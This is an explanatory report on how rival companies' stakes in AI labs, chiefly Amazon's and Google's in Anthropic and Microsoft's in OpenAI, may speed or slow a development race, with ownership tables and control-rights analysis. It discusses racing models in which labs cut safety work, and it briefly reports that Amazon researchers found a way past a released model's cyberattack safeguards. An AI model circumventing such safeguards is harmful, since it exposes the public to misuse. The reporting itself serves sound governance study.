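# Cross-investment between rival AI developers and its effect on racing

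## What cross-investment is and why it might change a race

A cross-investment is a financial stake that one AI developer holds in a competitor. The competitor does not have to hold a stake in return. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's Claude models, and together they own 28 percent of Anthropic. Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (2026). In the prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

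When rival companies own stakes in one another, the familiar worries are about prices and market power. In AI, there is also the question of whether these stakes lead developers to build more powerful systems faster or more slowly than they otherwise would.

### Labs, clouds and compute

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are independent companies, while Google's lab is a division. A cloud provider rents out computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud providers that also build their own models, so a lab that rents from them is paying a competitor.

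The labs rent compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's use of compute into serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a lab that wants to go faster without neglecting its customers or its safety work needs more compute, which is very expensive. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public disclosed $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion that it had raised from investors. The payments are spread over years, and a growing lab can meet many of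 them from sales, but it has to commit to the capacity before the sales arrive.

Few companies can supply capacity on that scale, and several of them have also become shareholders in the labs. In a compute-for-equity deal, a supplier of chips or cloud services invests in a lab that commits to buy from it. The lab often makes a take-or-pay commitment, which is a promise to pay for a set amount of computing power even if the lab doesn't use it.

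### Why a lab races when it fears the result

Developers are racing when, because a rival might get there first, they develop faster or with less care than they would choose together. If every lab would pick the same pace after talking it over, they are not racing, however fast they move.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe how safety cuts spread among racing companies. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others then make cuts to win back their places. The companies end up about where they would have been anyway, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all maintained their safety spending, but each expects to do better by cutting its own.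 The argument assumes that being first brings a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one, since a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

If labs are racing, the lab that gets ahead keeps the gain, while the danger it adds falls on everybody. Gan quantifies this as the racing hurdle, the reduction in cumulative catastrophe hazard that a lab requires before it accepts one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might strike, added up over the whole period. In his worked scenario, each of three racing labs requires a reduction of 8.3 percent to accept a month's delay, whereas 0.25 percent would be enough under a rule binding all three. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with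 69 months under the common rule.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and a racing pace, then calculates how strong the contest must be to produce that pace. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times what a common rule would require.

A lab may even race towards something it expects to be bad for it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. When there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may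 push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

But racing is not inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment and share one risk of disaster. When the firms are level, they can both pause if their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but they race if it is far beyond. Changes in incentives could therefore matter a good deal near the point where pausing gives way to racing, and hardly at all far from it.

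People who run labs describe the problem in similar terms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress and wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He committed his own company to admitting outside evaluators, but under his plan, limits on pace require coordination across the industry. Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and a leader may have its own reasons to favour limits on pace. Weeks later Anthropic filed to go public. These events fit sincere fear and commercial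 interest about equally well, and in a collective action problem both motives lead a lab to behave in much the same way.

### What one rival can hold in another

Cross-investment differs from common ownership, in which one outside investor, such as an index fund, holds shares in several competitors. The fund may want its companies to compete less fiercely, but it has to persuade their managers. Under cross-investment, the company that holds the stake also runs a competing lab and decides how fast that lab moves, and the gain or loss on the stake appears in its own accounts. Some companies are in both positions. According to Siegler (2026), *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

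The form of the stake matters, because it decides how much the holder gains when the rival does well.

A share is part ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the company's. It may or may not carry a vote. Amazon and Google hold a non-voting class of Anthropic shares, which otherwise has the same rights as ordinary shares except on conversion, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A stake is passive if it brings a share of profits but no say over decisions. A non-voting stake may not be passive in practice, since an investor that is also a large supplier has other ways to influence the company.

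A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, so its holder can share in the lab's growth if it thrives but remains a creditor if it fails. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon has already converted some of its Anthropic notes into stock, while Google has held its stake as shares outright. Amazon still has unconverted notes, subject to a 12 percent ownership cap that it chose not to waive for the listing. If all its notes became shares, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic, which is called its as-converted share. The 14.6 percent figure alone therefore understates how much Amazon stands to gain from Anthropic's success.

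A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that level, so the holder gains if the rival succeeds and bears no further cost if it fails. A revenue share is a claim on part of the lab's sales. It pays out even while the lab loses money, and it gives the holder an interest in the lab's near-term sales rather than its value in ten years. Investors have also taken profit shares; Siegler notes that Microsoft originally traded compute to OpenAI for them.

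### The case that a stake slows the race

A developer that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins, so it should give up less money or safety to prevent that.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100 that goes entirely to the winner. If A has no stake in B, winning instead of B leaves A 100 better off. If A owns 20 percent of B, that stake is worth 20 if B wins and nothing if A wins, so winning leaves A only 80 better off than losing. The price A paid for the stake doesn't affect this, because A has spent that money whoever wins. Economists describe the change with a profit weight, λ, which is how much a developer values one dollar of a rival's gain compared with one dollar of its own, and is 0.2 in this example.

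The drop changes A's decision only if that decision was close. Suppose A can speed up enough to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points, and the spending and added danger to itself amount to a loss of 9. Those ten points are worth 10 to A without the stake and 8 with it, so A speeds up only if there is no stake. If the loss were 5, A would speed up in both cases.

In the example, A's stake in B reduces A's incentive to win but not B's, because B owns nothing of A and still gains the full 100 from winning. If there is also a firm C in which A has no stake, A still gains the full 100 from beating C. If half of A's extra chance of winning comes at C's expense, A's gain from taking the prize averages 90 rather than 80.

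Several writers have proposed sharing the winnings for this reason, though usually without company stakes in mind. Askell and colleagues list conditions that make cooperation between labs easier, including limited losses for a company that holds back when others do not, and limited gains for one that races ahead while others hold back. A stake in the rival would help with both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing between companies as an option for weakening winner-takes-all dynamics. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that letting rivals buy into the leading company may make them less willing to run a risky race. He has rival nations in mind and claims only an effect "on the margin". All of these arguments are about incentives, and none rests on an observed case of a developer buying a stake and then slowing down.

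### The case that a stake speeds the race

The investment also gives the rival money, and often chips. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) similarly concludes that labs that pool data, computing power and research findings reach deployment sooner, and that expected damage rises unless someone charges them for the acceleration. That paper concerns exchanges of assets rather than purchases of shares, so it applies most directly to deals that include compute as well as money.

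Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the number of firms. When there are few firms, a better-funded one may spend enough of the money on safety to lower the risk. A stake in a rival could therefore shorten the race and still make it safer.

The effect on the race depends largely on what the rival would have done without the investment. Suppose B could also have bought ten points of winning chance for 9 but lacked the cash until A invested. A now drops its own purchase of speed and B makes one, so the total extra speed in the race is unchanged. If B could have raised the same money from a pension fund, its speed would have been the same either way, and the stake only restrains A. But if B needed A's money, and the gain to A from its own purchase far exceeded the cost, A still buys speed, B accelerates too, and the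 race gets faster.

The cash part of this argument looks fairly weak for Anthropic at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, so one more investor's money might not have changed much. Access to chips could matter more, and so could the money that arrived years earlier, when the company was small. Siegler regards the big technology companies' stakes as hedges on their own AI work, which fits the idea that owners have less to fear from losing. Siegler also sees the stakes as attempts to counter similar deals by competitors. If each deal prompts another, the labs receive more in total than any one investor set out to give them.

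### The order of the steps

The two effects can operate at once, so assessing a particular stake requires estimating both. The first step is to count the owner's holdings, including notes and warrants as well as shares, because they determine how much of a rival's gain the owner receives. The second is to examine the rights attached to those holdings, because a board seat or early access to a rival's plans can change behaviour in ways the two-firm example leaves out. One can then calculate how much the stake lowers the incentive to race and compare that with the acceleration from the computing contracts.

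An estimate built that way needs checking against real cases, such as Microsoft's long relationship with OpenAI and those in other industries where competitors have owned parts of one another. Competition law determines which stakes the authorities can allow, and which agreements to slow down. The last step is to choose the conditions to attach to an investment, such as limits on voting, information sharing and obligations to buy compute.

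## Listing who owns what

Each funding round changes investors' percentage stakes and their values, so a list of holdings needs dates. This table gives the latest figures as of early December 2026 for the main stakes and two smaller ones that are easy to overlook.

| Holder | Lab | Share of the lab | Paid in | Value | Builds rival models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% (19 Nov 2026); 23.6% as-converted | About $18bn | $161bn; $289bn as-converted | Yes (Nova) |
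| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% (19 Nov 2026) | About $33bn | $147bn | Yes (Gemini) |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | At least 0.9% (Nov 2026) | At least $10bn | At least $10bn | Not at the frontier |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least 0.1% (Nov 2026) | At least $1bn | At least $1bn | Yes (MAI) |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 25% as-converted (30 June 2026) | $11.9bn | About $310bn | Yes (MAI) |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% (1 Oct 2026) | $64.6bn | About $160bn | Not at the frontier |
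| Amazon | OpenAI | About 5% (July 2026) | $50bn | About $60bn | Yes (Nova) |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 4% (estimate, March 2026) | $30bn announced | About $50bn | Not at the frontier |
| Google | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Under 10% in 2015; current share unconfirmed | $900m in 2015 | Unconfirmed | Yes (Gemini) |
| Microsoft | Mistral | Probably under 1% | €15m in 2024 | Unconfirmed | Yes (MAI) |

The Anthropic values are based on the company's IPO price of $83 a share. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Lichtenberg and Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took Amazon's and Google's holdings from the final prospectus, so those rows are the most reliable in the table.

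The OpenAI values are rougher. Each is a percentage multiplied by $1.25 trillion, the valuation that Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gave for a round that was still open in November. The round could bring in $20 billion, less than 2 percent of that valuation, so it should hardly change the older percentages.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so the percentages come from its shareholders and from reporters. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, gave its own figures in its results, which 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) summarised. Amazon's 5 percent comes from a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Nvidia's 4 percent is a guess by Siegler, who calculated that $30 billion would buy about 3.5 percent and then allowed for an earlier investment of perhaps $100 million.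 An investment that small would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, so 3.5 percent may be more accurate.

Together, the four holders own a little under half of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which build competing models, own about 30 percent of OpenAI, close to the 28 percent of Anthropic that Amazon and Google own.

### The uncertain rows

The figures for Nvidia's and Microsoft's stakes in Anthropic are minimums because they include only the shares each bought at the listing. A year earlier, Nvidia had promised Anthropic $10 billion and Microsoft had promised $5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Microsoft must have paid some of it, since 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, reports that it gained $3.2 billion on Anthropic between April and June 2026.

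Nvidia's stake is less clear. Cape Fear Advisors infer that the $10 billion Nvidia spent at the listing was the money it had promised in 2025. If so, 0.9 percent may be its whole stake. If Nvidia had already paid $10 billion in Anthropic's February 2026 round, it would own another 386 million shares, for a total of about 3.8 percent. This calculation uses the round's share price as listed by Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, which is $259.14, or $25.91 after Anthropic's later ten-for-one split.

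Google acquired its interest in xAI by accident. In January 2015, Google and the fund manager Fidelity together bought just under 10 percent of SpaceX, then a rocket company. SpaceX took over xAI in 2026, which gave Google a stake in a rival lab without a new purchase. Later share sales and the takeover will have diluted Google's holding, so the 2015 figure is an upper limit, assuming Google hasn't bought more. Readers will need the current number from SpaceX's filings before relying on this row.

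Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French lab, is tiny by comparison. In February 2024 it invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Investors valued Mistral in the billions of euros at the time, so the stake is probably less than one percent.

### Counting Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon's stake in Anthropic shows why one holding can have several correct percentages. Before the listing, Amazon owned convertible notes and preferred stock, a class of shares common in private companies. The preferred stock became 1,644 million ordinary non-voting shares, and some of the notes converted into another 293 million, for a total of about 1,936 million. That was 14.6 percent of the 13,220 million Anthropic shares outstanding after the listing.

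Amazon's remaining notes could convert into 1,548 million more shares. Because conversion creates new shares, they count toward both Amazon's holding and Anthropic's total. Amazon's as-converted stake is therefore 3,484 million of 14,767 million shares, or 23.6 percent. Adding the new shares only to Amazon's holding would incorrectly give 26.4 percent. Conversion would dilute all other shareholders, and Google's stake would fall from 13.4 to about 12 percent.

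The 23.6 percent figure is usually the better one for estimating how much Amazon gains when Anthropic does well. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). With the stock at $83, a one-dollar rise in the share price adds about a dollar to the value of each share the notes can become, as it does for each share Amazon already owns.

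Anthropic, however, repays in cash any notes that haven't converted before they mature. Amazon lent a total of $6.2 billion through its notes, and the shares it has yet to receive from them were worth about $128 billion at the listing price. Unless Anthropic's value collapses, Amazon has a strong financial reason to convert the notes before they mature.

### How Amazon can be above its cap

Amazon's 14.6 percent stake appears to breach its 12 percent cap. Part of the explanation is that the cap restricts only the conversion of the notes and doesn't require Amazon to sell shares it acquired in other ways, such as its preferred stock. But the preferred stock alone came to 12.4 percent of the shares outstanding. By that measure, no notes could have converted, yet notes did convert into 293 million shares.

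The cap therefore seems to use a wider count of shares. Amazon's 1,936 million shares would be 12 percent of about 16.1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic would have 18.1 billion shares if it issued everything it might owe under employee options, unvested stock, Amazon's notes and other promises. A total of 16.1 billion would fit a definition that includes only some of those.

The remaining notes can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap. There would be more room if Amazon sold shares or Anthropic issued more to others. Amazon's financial exposure is already almost twice the 12 percent cap, so a regulator who saw only the cap might underestimate it.

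Google has its own limit of 14.99 percent, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If its purchase at the listing had taken it past a contractual threshold, Google would have received a note for the balance (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Here too, a cap on shares would not have limited how much money Google put in.

### The private placement

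Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock to seven chosen buyers in a private placement. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. They all paid the public price of $83 a share for non-voting stock and together acquired 2.4 percent of the company.

Not all of the $26 billion was new money. Google and AMD's purchases, worth $12.5 billion, counted towards financing they had already agreed to provide (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If Nvidia's purchase also fulfilled an earlier promise, only $3.5 billion was additional. Anthropic did get the promised money sooner and without the original conditions, so the placement may still have helped it move faster, but by much less than $26 billion of new funding would have.

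### Common errors

Pledges are often counted as payments. In April 2026 Google pledged up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion payable immediately and the rest subject to conditions. Zinner found that $10 billion of Google's financing was still available after the listing. Adding the full pledge to Google's $10 billion placement purchase would count one payment twice and include another that Google has not made.

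The gap between announced and actual investment can be larger still. Siegler notes that Nvidia first spoke of investing $100 billion in OpenAI over time, but the commitment in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) was $30 billion. The same announcement included $50 billion from Amazon, of which only $15 billion was due up front. Siegler estimated that the first payment would buy 1.8 percent of OpenAI and the full sum 5.9 percent. Until Amazon finished paying in the summer, the $50 billion figure overstated its stake by a factor of three.

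Another mistake is to combine figures from different dates. In June, Nolan put Amazon's position in Anthropic at $74 billion, noting that this was based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, which had since risen to $965 billion. Quoting the $74 billion beside the newer valuation would imply a stake of less than 8 percent. Ownership percentages also change over time. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI at the end of March, according to an extract from its accounts on bubbles.town, and about 25 percent three months later.

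Amazon's accounts can be misread in a similar way. Its whole position in Anthropic grew by more than a fifth in the first quarter of 2026, although the value of its Anthropic notes fell from $45.8 billion to $42.2 billion. Amazon had converted some of the notes into stock, and its preferred stock rose from $14.8 billion to $32 billion over the same three months, according to the extract in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

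Percentages and valuations also have to use the same count of shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation in headlines about Anthropic's listing covers all 18.1 billion shares that might one day exist, while the shares outstanding were worth $1.1 trillion. Multiplying Amazon's 14.6 percent stake by $1.5 trillion gives about $220 billion, but the shares it held were worth $161 billion.

Some values remain a matter of judgement even when the dates and the share count are settled. On 30 September Amazon carried its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors note that some difference is normal, because a company's valuation of its own debt takes its creditworthiness into account, but they found no explanation for the size of this one. Both companies now have a stock market price as a common reference.

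### The stake beside the holder's own business

A large stake may still be a small part of its owner's value. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic equalled about 5.5 percent of Amazon's own market value, according to Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*. If Anthropic lost half its value, Amazon would lose about $145 billion including the notes, or roughly 5 percent of its market value. That loss would matter to shareholders but would not endanger the company.

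To judge the effect on racing, it is more useful to compare the holder's stake with what it could earn from its own models. If a breakthrough in Amazon's Nova models cut Anthropic's value by $200 billion, Amazon would lose $47 billion on an as-converted basis. That loss would cancel nearly half the gain if the breakthrough were worth $100 billion to Amazon's own business. If it were worth $1 trillion, the loss would cancel less than 5 percent of the gain and probably wouldn't affect Amazon's decision to pursue it. Amazon does not publish a value for Nova, so an outsider has to try a range of figures.

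Microsoft depends more heavily on its rival. 陆 reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, and estimates that this was about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. The estimate uses a growth rate to reconstruct the total, so the true share could be quite different. Microsoft released seven models of its own that June, but if they displaced OpenAI's, Microsoft would risk much of its current AI income and its stake in OpenAI, worth about $310 billion.

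SoftBank's and Nvidia's stakes can give OpenAI more money to spend, but they can't restrain a competing effort, because neither company has a frontier model of its own to hold back.

### Which way the holdings run

Almost all the large holdings are stakes that cloud and chip companies own in labs. No two frontier labs have disclosed stakes in each other. As in the two-firm example, any restraint therefore applies to the owners, mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rather than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

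The closest thing to an ownership loop involves AMD. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, and AMD now owns 0.2 percent of Anthropic. If OpenAI exercised the whole warrant, it would indirectly own about 0.02 percent of Anthropic, which is far too small a stake to matter.

Some links between rivals involve no shares. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its supercomputers. SpaceX has an interest in Anthropic's ability to pay, but no part of Anthropic's profits, so the contract does not belong in a list of holdings.

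### Funds that back several labs

Common ownership is widespread among the funds. Forge Global lists Altimeter, Fidelity, Coatue and Sequoia among the investors in Anthropic's 2026 rounds. Altimeter and Fidelity also invested in OpenAI in October 2024. Fidelity was Google's partner in the 2015 SpaceX purchase as well, so it has backed three competing developers. The funds rarely publish the size of each stake, so their interests can't be measured as closely as Amazon's.

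A fund that owns similar amounts of OpenAI and Anthropic has little reason to care which wins, but it profits if faster progress raises the value of every lab. Since it doesn't run a lab, its holdings are weaker evidence of restraint than a stake held by a rival developer.

In October 2024, while OpenAI was raising $6.6 billion, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that it had asked investors not to fund five competitors: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the AI search company Perplexity and the workplace-search company Glean. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave a narrower account in his legal dispute with Elon Musk. He said that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

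Whichever version is right, OpenAI and Anthropic ended up with some of the same owners. Microsoft, Nvidia, Altimeter and Fidelity all took part in OpenAI's 2024 round and have since invested in Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI itself accepted $50 billion from Amazon, which was already one of Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders.

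## Reading the control and information rights

The size of a stake determines how much an investor gains when a lab does well. The rights in the lab's charter and contracts determine what the investor can make the lab do and how much the investor learns about the lab's plans. Those rights can be strong even when the holding is small, and almost absent when it is very large.

### Rights that matter without a majority

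In a private company, investors usually get their rights from an investors' rights agreement. The NVCA, the trade association of American venture capital firms, publishes a standard version (NVCA, 2024). These agreements most often cover information about the company, help with selling shares to the public, and the chance to buy into later funding rounds. An investor that also supplies compute may have further rights in a commercial contract, so both documents need reading.

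| Right | What it does | How it could change the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Help elect directors and approve mergers | Little effect unless the holder can swing the result |
| Board seat | Gives a vote on budgets, large contracts and the choice of chief executive | The director can argue for funding or delaying a training run |
| Observer seat | Gives access to board meetings and papers, without a vote | The holder can adjust its own pace to the lab's plans |
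| Veto | Blocks listed acts, such as issuing shares or borrowing heavily | Can slow a lab that needs money quickly |
| Consultation or advance notice | Lets the holder hear of a decision early and comment | Can delay the decision, or give the holder time to match a launch |
| Exclusivity | Makes the lab buy from, or sell through, the holder alone | Slows the lab if the holder runs short of chips |
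| Parity | Makes the lab offer its models on the holder's cloud as early as anywhere else | Can hold back a launch until that cloud is ready |
| First refusal | Lets the holder match an outsider's offer | Can deter other investors or suppliers |
| Funding conditions | Release money when the lab meets targets | Revenue targets reward earlier releases |
| Limit on the holder's own work | Stops the holder building certain competing systems | Slows the holder directly |

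A right of first refusal can discourage outside investors from bidding. A pension fund might need months to work out what a lab is worth before making an offer. If an existing investor can match that offer, the fund will get the shares only when that investor thinks the price is too high, so the fund may decide not to bid. A right of first offer deters outsiders less, because the existing investor has to bid before they do the work of valuing the lab.

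A board seat also has limits. Directors owe their duties to the lab, not to the investor that chose them, and may have to leave the room when the board discusses a competitor they work for. Observers generally don't owe the lab these duties, so the lab has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

Under American rules, a foreign investor's stake can fall within the scope of a national security review even if it doesn't give the investor control. The model agreement from NVCA (2025) groups control with board membership, observer rights and access to important non-public technical information, any of which can be enough. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, so these rules don't apply to their stakes, but the same rights would give them just as much information about a lab.

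### What the FTC staff found

Most such contracts are private. The best information about them comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in January 2024 ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC used its power to study business practices, which doesn't require suspicion of lawbreaking. It requested the investment agreements and side letters, and evidence of each investor's influence over launches, prices and hiring. It also asked who attended regular meetings between the partners.

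The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on documents that the companies supplied up to September 2024. By the time it was published in January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, according to press reports and the companies' own statements. Staff had to protect commercial secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership, and all three did not necessarily have every right described.

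The cloud companies held significant equity and revenue-sharing rights. Some of the five companies recognised that a cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright, while others were less receptive to the idea. The labs had also committed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

Formal control was more limited. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that the companies used these rights to varying degrees. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI, which it gave up in 2024. One person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

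The exclusivity and parity terms could affect release dates more directly. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively couldn't release a new model through its own service before launching it on its investor's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its own service. If the cloud company took three weeks longer to prepare, the lab's other customers would also wait three more weeks. This gives an investor some power over the pace of deployment without a vote, although a cloud company that earns money from the model has a reason to be ready on time.

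At least one partnership also let the companies exchange employees, who could work mostly inside the other company and develop products with its teams. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. Another document records interest in having senior engineers work with the partner to train models and research new designs.

### The separate statements

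Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, joined by Andrew Ferguson, wrote that the report left no doubt about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025). She valued its detail on the partnerships but dissented from the part on their possible consequences. There, staff discussed access to chips and engineers, the cost of changing cloud provider, and the use of sensitive information.

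Holyoak did not explain why she rejected that part, and referred to concerns in Ferguson's own statement. She also suggested studying whether contracts between cloud companies and labs might restrict free speech in consumer products.

The disagreement is mainly about what to infer from the report's findings. Staff wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and that the significance of the information advantages might need further evaluation. For assessing racing, the report is therefore more reliable on which rights existed than on how they affected competition.

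### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's listing made its arrangements much easier to examine. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which separate profit rights from voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
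| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. It has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, as Zinner reported. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

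Amazon and Google cannot vote for any director, despite owning 28 percent of the shares. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on charter changes that would damage its own rights. That could help Amazon protect the terms of its shares, but it wouldn't let Amazon delay a model.

Selling the shares would not give a buyer control either. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but even if one buyer bought all of Amazon's and Google's holdings, the founders would still have 50.1 percent of the general vote.

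The trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would run the company only after enough founders leave. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so a rival can't gain those votes by hiring them.

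Under this structure, investors can't use their votes to set Anthropic's pace, but that doesn't guarantee the pace will be slow. The founders could use their control to hold back a dangerous model or to release it early.

### What influence remains without votes

An investor can still influence a lab through the conditions it attaches to its funding. Rijo found that Google could make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Revenue targets give the lab a reason to release products sooner, whatever the investor intended. Anthropic removed the targets from the public contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have met them easily.

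The listing weakened that pressure. By Zinner's figures, the remaining $10 billion of conditional Google financing was less than a tenth of the roughly $117 billion Anthropic expected to keep from the listing and private placement. Missing a revenue target would have hurt Anthropic far more when it was smaller and had fewer ways to raise money.

Investors that supply a lab or distribute its products can also put pressure on it in other ways. Cloud marketplaces produced about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may give priority to their own computing needs, or to those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A partner that delivered chips late would slow Anthropic whether or not it had voting rights. Zinner cautions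 that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has put pressure on the company.

In June 2026 Amazon contributed to the sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models without using any right set out in a charter or contract. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, then spoke to the Treasury secretary. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

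Amazon's part in this is easy to overstate. A source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before the release. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

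Amazon's motives are also hard to infer. It might have gained from the withdrawal because it makes Nova, but it also stood to lose as a shareholder and reseller. Jassy told the Treasury secretary that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in a model that Anthropic had already released. Amazon's influence with officials probably came more from its size as a cloud provider than from its Anthropic shares, and selling the shares would not have removed that influence.

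### How information reaches an investor

Information about a rival's progress can make a developer speed up or relax, depending on how close the race is. An investor can get this information in five main ways.

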